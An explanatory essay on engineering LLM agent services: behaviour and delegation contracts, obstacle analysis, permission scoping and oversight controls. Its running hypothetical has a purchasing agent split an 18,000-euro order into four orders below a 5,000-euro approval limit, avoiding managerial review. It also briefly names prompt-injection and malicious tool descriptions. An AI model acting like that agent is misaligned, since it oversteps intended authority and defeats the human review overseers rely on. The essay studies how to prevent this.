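# Specifying, verifying and assigning responsibility for AI agent services that pursue delegated goals

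## What changes when a service is given a goal

Service computing is the branch of software engineering that builds applications from programs other parties own and run. A shop's website may call one company's service to charge a credit card and another's to book a delivery, and the shop's programmers never see the code behind either. The shop chooses each operation, and the service performs it.

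Companies have begun to offer a different kind of service, built on large language models. The customer gives it a delegated goal, an outcome that the software must work out how to reach, such as getting new laptops for a department or explaining why a server failed. Enterprises are starting to give such software real professional work, according to *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate the software and its human supervisors together. Anyone who has to specify, buy or approve such a service inherits the methods of service computing. Most of these methods remain useful, but they rest on assumptions that a delegated goal can break.

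### Conventional services and what they assume

Papazoglou, Traverso and colleagues (2008), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, describe a service as an autonomous, platform-independent piece of software that developers can describe, publish, discover and combine with others. Its provider publishes an interface that lists the service's operations and the data each one takes and returns. Huhns and Singh (2005), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, explain that a consumer who doesn't know the provider can find the service by searching a registry where the provider has entered its description. The consumer's program then connects to the service and calls it. Their example is a hospital that buys catheters from whichever vendor offers the best terms and switches to another when the first runs out of stock.

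All of this assumes that the caller chooses the operation. The provider is responsible for carrying it out as described, and the caller is responsible for requesting it. Testing also depends on equal inputs giving similar outputs. If a sample order gets the right confirmation in a test, the same order should get the same confirmation next week.

Composition joins several services into a larger one. Huhns and Singh give the example of a digital camera sale: the shop's software records the sale, debits the customer's card, sends the order to the shipping department, receives its approval for next-day delivery and updates the inventory. Programmers write this sequence as a workflow, in a language such as BPEL (Business Process Execution Language), and an engine executes it. The workflow must also specify in advance what happens in exceptional cases, such as when the camera ships but the debit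 fails. In 2008 Papazoglou and colleagues called composition "largely a static affair", in which designers anticipate every interaction.

Two services with the same interface can still differ in speed, availability, reliability and security, together known as quality of service. A service level agreement is a provider's promise to a customer about such measurable qualities, for instance that 99 per cent of requests will get an answer within two seconds. Operators monitor these measurements and can reroute requests to a less busy backup when a service falls behind. When something breaks, they look for the root cause, assuming they can trace the fault to a component, although Papazoglou and colleagues warned that a new component could overload existing ones and bring down systems that seemed unrelated to it. Even so, an engineer could expect to end the search at some part that no longer matched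 its description.

### Agents before language models

Researchers were already bringing agents and services together twenty years ago. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) defined an agent as a self-contained computer system, situated in an environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. He contrasted agents, which control their choice of action, with objects, a standard building block of programs. Objects are "totally obedient to one another", because any object can call another's public operations and the other carries them out. In one of his examples, every part on a factory line has an agent whose objective is to get the part to the end of the line with the right operations done, and which negotiates with the agents of the machines along the way.

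Jennings had no quantitative data showing that this approach worked better than others, and he named two drawbacks. Designers cannot foresee the pattern and outcome of agents' interactions. They also struggle to predict the behaviour of the whole system from its parts, because some of it is emergent, meaning that nobody can deduce it from the parts' specifications. In practice, designers avoided both problems by using protocols they could analyse formally, imposing rigid organisational structures, or limiting how agents could interact. He conceded that these restrictions also limit the power of the approach.

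Services researchers, meanwhile, were moving towards agents. Huhns and Singh argued that future services would need initiative, autonomy and the ability to negotiate commitments. Later the same year, *Research Directions for Service-Oriented Multiagent Systems* (Huhns, Singh and colleagues, 2005) set out a 15-year plan for merging services and agents. By the end of the plan, systems of agents would detect and correct their own misbehaviour. Papazoglou and colleagues expected users to state their needs as goals, though in "some formal request language".

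None of this settled how to specify or check an agent that takes its goal in ordinary words. Designers could mostly avoid those questions because the older agents were so narrow. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Services Computing* that these agents relied on hand-crafted knowledge of one domain. Their designers had in effect written out what they could do. The agents also interacted through fixed protocols, which Huhns and colleagues counted among the field's limitations. Huhns and colleagues added that the behaviour of large agent systems was extremely difficult, sometimes impossible, to predict.

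### What a language-model agent does

An agent in the current sense is software in which a language model decides which actions to take towards a goal. It works in a loop, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes a standard version. The model receives its standing instructions and the user's task, then responds with a tool call, which is a request to an outside program consisting of the tool's name and a set of arguments. For an ordering tool, the arguments might be the supplier, the product and the quantity. The tool runs and its result goes back to the model, which makes another call or writes a final answer. Yagubyan capped the loop at ten rounds. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is the agent's trajectory, and the stored record of it is a trace.

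Nobody has to write this workflow in advance, and it may differ from one run to the next. Yagubyan gave 19 tasks to six models, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation had to come from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearly structured tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found similar variation on factual questions, with between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs of the same question. Answers were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time where the runs mostly agreed, and 41 to 65 per cent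 where they varied widely.

Both experiments kept the environment fixed. In live use, small differences in what the tools return can cause runs to diverge even if the operator removes all randomness from the model's choice of words, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026).

This kind of variation is not always harmful. In Yagubyan's data, differing arguments did not predict failure, since many were different ways of writing the same thing. But the size of an order is also an argument, and a difference in it between runs would matter a good deal.

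### From agent to agent service

Deng and colleagues define an agentic service as an autonomous agent "exposed and managed as a service entity", with descriptions, interfaces and records that let other people find, combine, run, monitor, audit and update it under explicit constraints. They divide it into intent (the goals it accepts and the abilities its provider claims for it), state (its memory, context and progress) and control (its tools, limits and points of intervention). The goal may come from a person or from an event that someone has authorised as a trigger, such as a monitoring alert.

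*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a self-described manifesto, describes an agentic service as one that accepts goals, constraints and context, evaluates possible actions, calls tools or other services, and returns an outcome together with its provenance, confidence, cost and risk. The paper summarizes such a service as an agent plus a service contract, a harness and governance metadata. The harness is the software around the agent that enforces its permissions, records its actions and can stop it. The metadata make those actions traceable and revocable.

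Together, the two accounts define an agent service as an agent that a provider offers to others with a stated scope, limits, records and someone responsible for it. On this view, whether an agent counts as a service depends very little on the model's skill. The same agent can be a service in one company and a prototype in another, depending on whether it is offered on these terms.

By that standard Beheshti and colleagues find most current agents wanting. They name five engineering deficits:

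- Agents lack formal capability contracts. A conventional web service has a machine-readable interface, whereas providers advertise agents in natural-language descriptions that nobody has verified and that bind no one.
- Developers assemble groups of agents ad hoc, in program code, instead of using declarative models that would allow verification and optimisation.
- Hardly anyone monitors quality of service (speed, reliability, factual accuracy, compliance with policy) across a workflow of several agents.
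- Lifecycle management has barely begun. There is no established practice for numbering versions of an agent, noticing that its behaviour has shifted, or handling an update to the model underneath.
- Security is badly underdeveloped. Attackers can plant instructions in text that the agent reads, extract data through it, widen its privileges or supply it with malicious tool descriptions.

The field lacks established practice more than it lacks ideas. Deng and colleagues cite proposals for several of the missing pieces, including service level agreements adapted to agents and behaviour contracts, which are versioned statements of what an agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must stop or ask.

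Beheshti and colleagues go further and call current agents unsuitable for enterprise and public-sector deployment. Outside evidence does not support that claim. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use, about a quarter of which served tens of thousands of people a day or more. The builders had managed this largely by limiting their agents' autonomy, and 68 per cent of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Jennings described much the same remedy in 2000, with much the same loss of flexibility. The study did find some of the deficits. Three quarters of teams did without formal benchmarks, and newer models could break a working agent, so some teams kept the old model running beside the new one. The survey ended in late 2025 and was skewed towards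 the researchers' own professional networks, so its percentages are only a rough guide to current practice.

The two papers that supply the definitions are research agendas from the services community. Deng and colleagues survey other people's systems and set out a roadmap. Beheshti and colleagues call for action and argue that services researchers should lead the field. Neither paper offers much evidence of its own. The papers are also not independent, since Schahram Dustdar and Albert Zomaya co-wrote both, and Dustdar also co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Their agreement on what is wrong is therefore weaker evidence than data from people who run agents.

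### Emergence, goal-directedness and a purchasing case

Fixing several of the five deficits looks like routine, overdue work for which service computing already has methods. But Beheshti and colleagues single out two properties of agent services, emergence and goal-directedness, for which those methods are not enough.

Jennings raised the problem of emergence, in which interacting agents make a system behave in ways that no one would have expected from their individual specifications. Ordinary services also produce surprises in combination, as the overloaded components in the 2008 roadmap show, but agents widen the range of possible surprises. A conventional component can perform only its listed operations, while an agent may choose whom to contact, what to ask for and what to do with the answer, so a tester has more combinations to cover.

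When someone delegates a goal, even to a single agent, the agent decides how to achieve it, so its interpretation of the request determines which operations it performs. The resulting problems are easy to miss because each operation may be correct on its own.

In a hypothetical case, a company's agent buys equipment and may place orders of up to 5,000 euros without approval. Someone asks it for laptops that cost 18,000 euros in total, and it places four orders of 4,500 euros each. The ordering system permits all four. The limit was meant to ensure that a person reviewed any large purchase before the company committed the money, but nobody reviewed this one.

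In a conventional purchasing service, an employee would have entered the order. A single order for 18,000 euros would have gone to a manager, and the employee would have been responsible for splitting it into four orders of 4,500 euros, each below the 5,000-euro limit. Here, the requester gave the agent a goal and never had to choose between one order and four. A tester could have watched the agent submit a single order for approval on the same request the day before and learned little about what it would do on the next run. An engineer looking for a faulty component would find that the ordering tool placed valid orders and the limit check correctly compared each one with 5,000 euros.

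Limits of this form are fairly common outside constructed cases. A purchasing procedure in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) begins by confirming that the expense is under 250 dollars. In a design from *Think Before You Act* (2026), a procurement agent must suspend an order for 45,000 dollars and refer it to a manager, because the order is irreversible and exceeds a threshold of 10,000. Five orders of 9,000 dollars would each fall below that threshold, although other rules in the design might still apply to them. Beheshti and colleagues recognise the gap in their own procurement example, where an agent stays within its technical permissions but exceeds the authority the organisation meant to delegate.

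People also get around spending limits. In Colombia, according to *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), public bodies bunch their purchases just below the value at which they would have to hold a tender. Splitting one purchase into several explains little of this. Bunched purchases were only 0.6 percentage points more likely than other small purchases to have a companion purchase from the same supplier within 45 days, against a base rate of 2 per cent. Contracts just under the threshold were also more likely than those just over it to receive additions after the award (48.9 against 44.1 per cent). An addition of more than a few per cent takes such a contract over the threshold after the buyer has already chosen the easier procedure. A ban on splitting would have prevented only one way of avoiding a tender. But a Colombian official decided how to package each purchase, and an auditor can ask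 that official why. In the constructed case, the company has four valid orders, but no person chose to divide them.

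## Writing a specification for a delegated goal

The purchasing agent in the constructed case broke no written rule when it split the laptop order, because no rule required a person to review large purchases. A specification for a delegated goal has to include such rules, but the formats developers use to describe services were not designed to express them.

### From operations to agent cards

The Web Services Description Language (WSDL), which dates from 2001, lists a service's operations, the data types in each request and reply, and the address to call. OpenAPI, a later format, does much the same for services that programs reach through ordinary web requests. A program can use either one to check that an order for laptops contains a product code and a whole number for the quantity. Apart from free-text comments, neither describes what changes in the world when a request succeeds.

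Semantic Web researchers published OWL-S in 2004 to fill that gap. It describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For an ordering service, a precondition might be that the buyer has an account, and the effect that the buyer owes the supplier money. A planning program could chain services by matching the effects of one to the preconditions of the next. But these conditions apply to one use of a service at a time. "The order is at most 5,000 euros, or a manager has approved it" is a valid precondition, and each of the four laptop orders meets it.

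Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A tool's definition contains a name, a schema for its parameters and, optionally, a schema for its results, which is roughly what WSDL offered. It may also include annotations that indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an annotation is missing, the agent's software should assume the riskier answer.

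Annotations are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so the agent's side must not trust annotations unless it has another reason to trust the server. The maintainers argue that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is a contract and belongs in a layer that can enforce it. They also warn that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session, which no annotation on a single tool can express. Similarly, accurate annotations on an ordering tool would show that a second call places a second order, but not the combined effect of four orders.

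Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Each agent publishes a card with its name, provider, skills, network addresses and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a client sees nothing of its tools, model, memory or plan. Some entries on the card are binding. For example, if the card does not offer push notifications, a client that requests them must receive an error. Skills are much looser, and Google Cloud's reference documentation, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines them as "largely a descriptive concept", covering behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. Ghumare compares the examples listed under a skill to product copy. A provider can sign its card cryptographically, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since,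 but not that its claims are true.

Nothing in a chain of delegating agents detects an agent that declares one ability and exercises another, according to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026). Red Hat's AgentTrust tool reads the card listing an agent's declared skills and generates requests to test it. It might ask a weather agent for the weather in Paris, to schedule a meeting, and how much snow Boston had last winter. The snow question sounds like part of the declared skill but falls outside it, because the agent offers only current conditions. Violations clustered around such near misses. Some agents also called an undeclared tool before politely refusing the request, and only the trace revealed the call. Red Hat gives no violation rates, and AgentTrust relies partly on a language model as judge, which may miss the same problems as the agent.

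If a purchasing agent passed every such test, its card would accurately describe what it can do but would not cover what this particular customer wants it to avoid.

### What a goal leaves out

An employee who entered the laptop order by hand would have known that the company reviews large purchases, that the machines must run its software, and that a dozen identical laptops are easier to repair than a dozen different ones. The ordering service's interface didn't have to include any of this because the employee already knew it. Once the agent chooses the operations, someone has to state these constraints or leave the agent to guess.

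According to Song's *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a coding assistant that works from a prose document fills each gap with its own default, and nobody reviews the defaults until one fails. Song adds that requirements tend to cover the case where everything goes well and omit what the agent must refuse.

Requirements engineers were already working on this problem in the early 1990s, when Axel van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed KAOS, a method that starts from goals instead of operations. The analyst breaks a goal into subgoals by asking how the system can meet it, and finds the broader goal behind it by asking why it matters. The analyst keeps dividing subgoals until a single person, device or program can take responsibility for each one. In the purchasing case, asking why the 5,000-euro limit exists reveals the unstated goal of having large commitments reviewed.

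First versions of goals are usually too optimistic. Van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier therefore set out a technique in 2000 called obstacle analysis. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if O and the known facts D about the setting together imply that G fails, and D does not rule O out. The analyst negates the goal, works backwards through D to find conditions that would make the negation true, and decides how to handle each one, for example by preventing the obstacle, weakening the goal, giving the task to someone else or repairing the damage afterwards.

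KAOS analysts refined goals down to what programmers would build. An agent does much of that refinement itself, and an analyst who fixed every step in advance would turn the agent back into a workflow. For a delegated goal, it makes more sense for the analyst to leave most "how" questions to the agent and focus on "why" questions and obstacles. The analysis still finds only obstacles that follow from recorded facts. An analyst who didn't know that the ordering system checks orders one at a time would probably miss order splitting.

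### The parts of a behaviour contract

Engineers need the results of this analysis in a form they can test against. Song proposes a behaviour contract, adapted from design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer devised in the 1980s. Meyer had programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs, after it runs, and throughout. Song's contract for an agent is b = (C, I, A, V, G):

- C is the context: the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent must have. A purchasing agent would need the requester's identity, the budget and current prices.
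- I is the input that starts the work, which may be a request, an event or a sub-task from another agent.
- A is the set of acceptable outcomes.
- V is the verdict, a procedure that grades a trajectory as pass, fail or indeterminate. Program code checks matters such as permissions and arithmetic, and a language model with a rubric grades matters such as the quality of an explanation.
- G is the operating envelope, which limits time, cost and tool calls and contains absolute prohibitions.

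An agent can reach a goal in many ways, so a goal has a set of acceptable outcomes. In one of Song's examples, a program has to place 1,300 kilowatts of demand in two data centres with room for 1,000 and 500. Any split that totals 1,300 kilowatts and stays within both capacities passes, and a test that accepted only one particular split would reject correct answers. The opposite mistake is to define the set so broadly that it includes outcomes nobody wanted.

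In the same example, evidence is missing if demand is 600 kilowatts, the second site has room for 400, and there is no record for the first. Code written in a common style treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortfall of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. Song's version reports insufficient evidence and names the first site. When a record shows that the first site has no room, both versions correctly report the shortfall.

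To keep these situations apart, Song gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Constructed purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a value | The department has spent 3,200 euros on laptops |
| Empty match | The lookup worked and found nothing | The ledger shows no laptop orders |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed | The ledger timed out |
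| Stale | The value is too old to rely on | The figure dates from last quarter |

An empty match counts as a verified negative only if the contract's owner has decided the source is complete enough. A ledger that omits purchases on company credit cards can't show that a department bought nothing. Song's test used no language model, so it demonstrates the distinction but doesn't measure how often agents get it wrong.

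Song's contract sets separate conditions for three ways an agent can stop when it cannot finish a task. The agent abstains, and says so, when evidence is missing, stale or contradictory. It escalates when an accountable person should make the decision. It asks the caller to clarify when the request is ambiguous. Recording these separately shows whether the problem was the data, the risk or the request. Song also counts avoidable abstentions, because otherwise an agent could pass its safety tests by referring everything to people.

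Each contract covers one consequential decision and has one accountable owner on the business side, who approves the intended behaviour. Each rule has a permanent number that tests and runtime checks refer to. The contract doesn't refer to the tests or checks, so engineers can rename a tool without revising the contract. The contract also sets release targets, such as a pass^k of 100 per cent for safety rules, which means that all k repeated runs of every test case must succeed.

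Song tested the method only on small examples, and the main one uses invented figures. Song also concedes that passing the tests does not rule out failures that the contract omits.

### Hard rules, soft rules and a probability

Some breaches matter far more than others. An agent that addresses a customer too casually can correct itself in the next message, but one that has sent out personal data can't take it back. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, builds this difference into the form of the contract. A follow-up by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restates the definition, using some of Song's letters for different things:

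C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts. The I rules, or invariants, concern the state of the session, such as whether an output contains personal data. The G rules, for governance, concern actions, such as spending money or calling a forbidden tool. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract, but a breach of a soft rule does not if the agent corrects it in time. R, the recovery mechanism, uses the broken soft rule and the current state to supply a short sequence of corrective actions. If it has none, a human operator or the program coordinating the agents decides what to do. Other contract languages add rules about the order of actions. For example, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses temporal logic to express them.

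Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the share of soft rules. Over a session that runs from step 0 to step T, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if two conditions hold, assuming the preconditions were met at the start:

Pr[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t ] ≥ p

Pr[ whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p

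The agent must break no hard rule during the session, with probability at least p. With probability at least p, it must also recover within k steps whenever the share of broken soft rules exceeds δ. (This k is unrelated to the k in pass^k.) For example, if a contract has ten soft rules, p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, one broken soft rule is within the tolerance. If two are broken at once, the agent has three steps to return to at most one. It must meet this deadline every time in at least 99 out of 100 sessions, and it must break no hard rule in at least 99 out of 100.

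With p = 0.99, an agent can satisfy the contract and still break a hard rule in one session out of a hundred. The word "hard" describes how the contract treats a breach, but only a check outside the model can stop the action itself. The tolerance δ gives every soft rule equal weight and sets no time limit on breaches within it, so in the example an agent could ignore the same soft rule for the whole session and still comply. The recovery window closes when the session ends, so an agent that finishes with two soft rules broken has failed, however recently it broke them.

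Bhardwaj shows with a calculation why recovery is attractive. If an agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, it complies throughout T steps with probability q^T. For q = 0.99 and 100 steps, that is about 37 per cent. If recovery repairs a breach with probability r, the chance that the agent avoids or repairs every breach is at least 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r), or 95 per cent for r = 0.95. The calculation depends heavily on independence. An agent that has misunderstood its task may well break the same rule at every step and fail to repair the breach each time for the same reason.

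Bhardwaj also tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents under contract kept their hard rules 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Recovery always worked for the most capable models, but for the weakest it worked only 17 per cent of the time, compared with the 95 per cent in the calculation. The paper also reports that contracts caught five to seven soft breaches per session that agents without contracts missed, which is to be expected, since an agent without a contract has no soft rules to check.

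### Whether recovery loosens the limits

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, object to R. They argue that in systems that govern agents by thresholds, automatic recovery means relaxing a threshold after a breach, so an attacker could provoke breaches to make the system raise its own limits. Errors from a loose limit are also harder to undo. A person can reverse a decision that blocked a legitimate action, but money that has left through a loose limit may be gone for good. They would accept a contract of Bhardwaj's kind only if R meant stopping, logging the event and notifying a person.

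Bhardwaj's proposal is slightly different. In the definition, R applies only to soft rules and returns corrective actions, with a person as the fallback. The definition neither mentions thresholds nor forbids corrective actions that change them, so the objection does expose a gap. A contract can close it by allowing recovery to change the agent's work but never the rules. For example, if a purchasing agent must obtain three offers and has two, it may look for a third. If it can't find one, it must escalate rather than decide that two are enough.

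Stopping at every breach, as Marín and Chaudhary prefer, would be even safer for irreversible actions, but it would waste a manager's time when the breach is a missing offer. They acknowledge a related drawback in their design, which can tighten limits automatically but needs a person to loosen one that is too tight. They have not yet tested the design empirically.

### Rewriting the purchasing contract

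A first contract for the constructed purchasing agent might contain these rules:

- R01. Order equipment that meets the request, or refer the request to a manager with the reason.
- R02 (hard). Place no order above 5,000 euros without a manager's approval.
- R03 (hard). Buy only from approved suppliers.
- R04 (soft). Obtain three offers before ordering. If one is missing, obtain it within three steps or escalate.
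- R05. Abstain if a price is unavailable or more than a day old.
- R06. Ask the requester to clarify if the request gives no quantity.

The agent places its four orders of 4,500 euros each. R02 holds for every order, so C_hard(t) equals 1 at every step. The laptops meet the request, so the outcome belongs to the acceptable set. The run would pass under both Song's verdict and Bhardwaj's definition, and so would a hundred repetitions of it.

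Obstacle analysis starts from the goal behind R02, which is that a person with authority reviews a purchase before the company commits more than 5,000 euros to one need. The negation is that the company has committed more than that without the review. An analyst can derive several obstacles from the facts that the ordering system checks each order separately, an agent may place several orders, and buyers can amend orders later. The agent may split one request into several orders, or spread them over a month. Two agents may each buy half. An agent may place a small order and then enlarge it, much as Colombian buyers added to contracts that had started just below the tender threshold. R02 might rule out the last of these if the system checks amendments, but it does not rule out the others.

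All of them involve a total that no single order shows. One fix is to require approval when a proposed order, added to everything the company has already committed to the same need, brings the total above 5,000 euros. The first laptop order would then go through, and the second, which would bring the total to 9,000, would need approval. But the company would already have bought a quarter of the laptops without review, leaving fewer options for a manager who would have refused the purchase or negotiated a quantity discount.

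Marín and Chaudhary's worked example has the same weakness. An agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to one destination. Each transfer passes when checked individually, and a check on the sequence blocks only the fifth. That check also groups payments by destination, so it would not connect four laptop orders placed with four different suppliers.

A better rule therefore includes the expected cost of the whole need. Let n be the need, o the proposed order or amendment, v(o) the amount it adds, S(n) the total that anyone has already committed to n, and E(n) the expected cost of meeting n in full. The new rule, R07, replaces R02:

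R07 (hard). The larger of E(n) and S(n) + v(o) is at most 5,000 euros, or a manager has approved at least that amount for n.

For the laptops, E(n) is 18,000 euros, so the request goes to a manager before the first order. If the agent underestimates E(n), the running total still catches the excess later. Under Song's numbering scheme, R02 keeps its number after it is retired, and the contract gets a new version because the required behaviour has changed.

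R07 requires evidence that R02 did not, because the agent has to know S(n). If the ledger times out, the agent must abstain rather than assume S(n) is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluate each step without reference to earlier ones, so their kind of contract could check R07 only if the harness kept a running total in the current state. A company must also settle two questions of authority, namely who may approve the spending and how several agents share one budget.

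Someone must also decide what counts as one need. If the agent decides, it could classify the laptops as four needs and satisfy R07 as easily as it satisfied R02. The ordering system could instead treat all purchases of the same category by the same department within 30 days as one need, unless a person separates them. This rule would send some unrelated small purchases to a manager and miss a need that stretches over two months. A longer window would miss fewer such needs but cause more unnecessary reviews.

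### What resists formal statement

The 30-day window is a workable stand-in for a judgement about purpose, but "good value", which the requester surely also wanted, is harder to turn into a rule. A rule to accept the lowest of three offers is easy to check, but may get the company laptops that need replacing after two years. A rule based on cost over the machine's lifetime is better, but it requires estimates of repair costs, resale prices and the value of the time a slow computer wastes. Each refinement makes the agent's target more exact, but that target may still differ from what the requester would have chosen.

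Song proposes that a language model grade such qualities against a rubric, after at least two experts have independently labelled a sample of cases. According to Song, persistent disagreement between the experts usually means that the rule is ambiguous and should go back for review. Review may not help with "good value", because two experienced buyers can understand the rule in the same way and still disagree about whether a longer warranty is worth another 80 euros. (p, δ, k)-satisfaction does not resolve this either, because it assumes that each rule is either true or false at each step. If the grader is inconsistent, a measured compliance rate of 95 per cent reflects that inconsistency as well as the agent's behaviour.

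A contract can still settle part of the question. It can cap the price of a standard laptop as a hard rule, require three offers as a soft rule, and require the agent to record which offers it rejected and why. The manager who reviews purchases above 5,000 euros can then judge whether those reasons are good enough. Below that amount, the company is relying on the agent's judgment, and the contract's owner should knowingly approve that choice.

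## Granting authority and setting budgets

An agent's judgement is expensive to test and supervise, so a company should first ask whether the task needs judgement at all. Song would choose an agent only if evaluation shows that its benefits justify its cost, delay and operational complexity. Engineers can check this by testing an agent and a fixed workflow against the same behaviour contract.

A workflow is better whenever designers can write down the steps, because it performs only the operations they chose and its code applies explicit business rules the same way every time. Beheshti and colleagues see a role for agents in tasks whose steps nobody can fully anticipate, and they expect agents to work alongside fixed procedures. In the constructed purchasing case, a workflow can reorder printer toner at a negotiated price, but the company may well need an agent to find laptops that can run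 an unusual design program when suppliers all describe their machines differently. Even then, the agent would not need authority to spend money, since it could compare offers and leave the approval check and the order to a workflow.

### Levels of delegation

Beheshti and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy and give the minimum control for each. The purchasing examples in the last column are constructed.

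| Level | What the agent does | Minimum control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Advises only | Provenance and explanation | Compares laptops and cites its sources |
| L1 | Recommends a tool call | Human approval | Drafts an order for an employee to submit |
| L2 | Acts within bounds | Delegation contract and harness | Orders standard equipment up to 5,000 euros |
| L3 | Orchestrates several steps | Continuous monitoring and revocation | Equips an office with the help of other agents |
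| L4 | Acts autonomously where the consequences are high | Certification, audit and a liability model | Signs a five-year supply contract |

The controls presumably accumulate, since a monitor at L3 needs a delegation contract to compare the agent's actions with. The scale also combines task length with the harm a mistake could do, although the two can vary separately. An irreversible payment takes one step but may need L4 controls. Beheshti and colleagues give no test for assigning a level. A cautious company would base the level on the most harmful action the agent's access allows, because an "advisory" agent with a working password for the ordering system can place orders.

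A delegation contract records the authority that a person or organisation gives an agent for a particular goal, whereas a behaviour contract describes how the agent must behave for anyone who uses it. Beheshti and colleagues list six things it must specify. For a constructed job, equipping a new office, they might read:

- **Scope:** laptops, furniture and network hardware for the new office.
- **Authority:** request offers and place orders with approved suppliers.
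- **Constraints:** spend at most 20,000 euros in total.
- **Duration:** six weeks, or until the office is ready.
- **Revocability:** the head of procurement can withdraw the authority at any time, but orders already placed stand unless the supplier agrees to cancel them.
- **Accountability:** the office manager answers for the budget, and every order carries the contract's number.

There is no agreed format for such a contract yet. Beheshti and colleagues themselves treat its formal definition as an open research question.

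### Why permission does not show intention

Software usually enforces a grant of authority through credentials, which are data that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. The most common arrangement is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program act for a user in another. It expresses permissions as scopes, such as "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a scope doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the documents it concerns, who may receive them, how many calls the agent may make, or that the permission should end with the task.

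Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount passes the access check, but the check cannot show whether it needed a manager's decision or the customer's consent. In their formal definition, an action α fails in this way if the site's access control accepts it but α lies outside I_O, the set of actions the owner intended. Each of the four laptop orders in the constructed case would meet this definition.

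Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a credential that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Nothing in the credential prevents the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

Kaul and colleagues propose checking each action against the credential, a set of rules signed by the owner, and the site's description of what the action changes and whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest verdict applies, and a manager's approval cannot widen what the credential allows. This catches more mistakes, but the system still has only the owner's written rules and no direct access to I_O.

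### Narrowing authority at each handoff

An agent that equips an office may hand parts of the job to other agents. Song's rule is that delegation cannot expand privilege:

A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ A(caller)

Here A stands for a set of allowed actions, the parent is the agent that delegates, and the caller is whoever made the original request. In a constructed example, an employee asks the purchasing agent for a monitor:

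| Action | Purchasing agent | Employee | Most a sub-agent may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place orders | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 1,000 euros | Up to 1,000 euros |
| Read other departments' contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Read the employee's payslips | No | Yes | No |

The caller's rights matter because an agent often has wider access than the people it serves. If the formula left out those rights, the employee could ask the agent to have a sub-agent fetch contracts that the employee is not allowed to open. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The intersection is only an upper limit. A sub-agent that compares prices needs only the right to request offers, so it should receive no other rights.

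In Song's design, the control layer computes these rights at every handoff. The delegating agent can't declare them itself, because an agent that has misread its task or followed a planted instruction could claim any rights. An agent that another agent creates during a run starts with no access of its own.

The rule can be too strict. A company may want a purchasing agent so that employees who cannot place orders can still get equipment, but the intersection contains no ordering rights if the employee has none. The company then has to grant the extra authority openly, either by giving the employee a limited right to order through the agent or by making the manager who approves the request the caller.

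Computing the intersection also requires a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower. Spending limits are easy to compare, but someone has to decide whether "office equipment" includes standing desks. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent, leaves each domain to define this ordering. It also allows conditions, such as permission to act only when the region is the EU.

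Song adds that every change of state must have one named owner. Suppose the laptop agent and the network agent both notice that the office has no docking stations. If both are allowed to order, the company may get two sets. If only the purchasing agent can order and the other two can only send it proposals, it receives two proposals and places one order. The handoff record also carries a unique key for each change, so the ordering system can recognise a retry as the same order. The record limits the number of handoffs and the time allowed, so every delegation ends.

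### Identity, credentials and revocation

These rules work only if other systems can tell which agent is acting and for whom. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), many people give an agent their own password or run it in their own account. The records then don't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against permanent access keys, which work for anyone who finds them.

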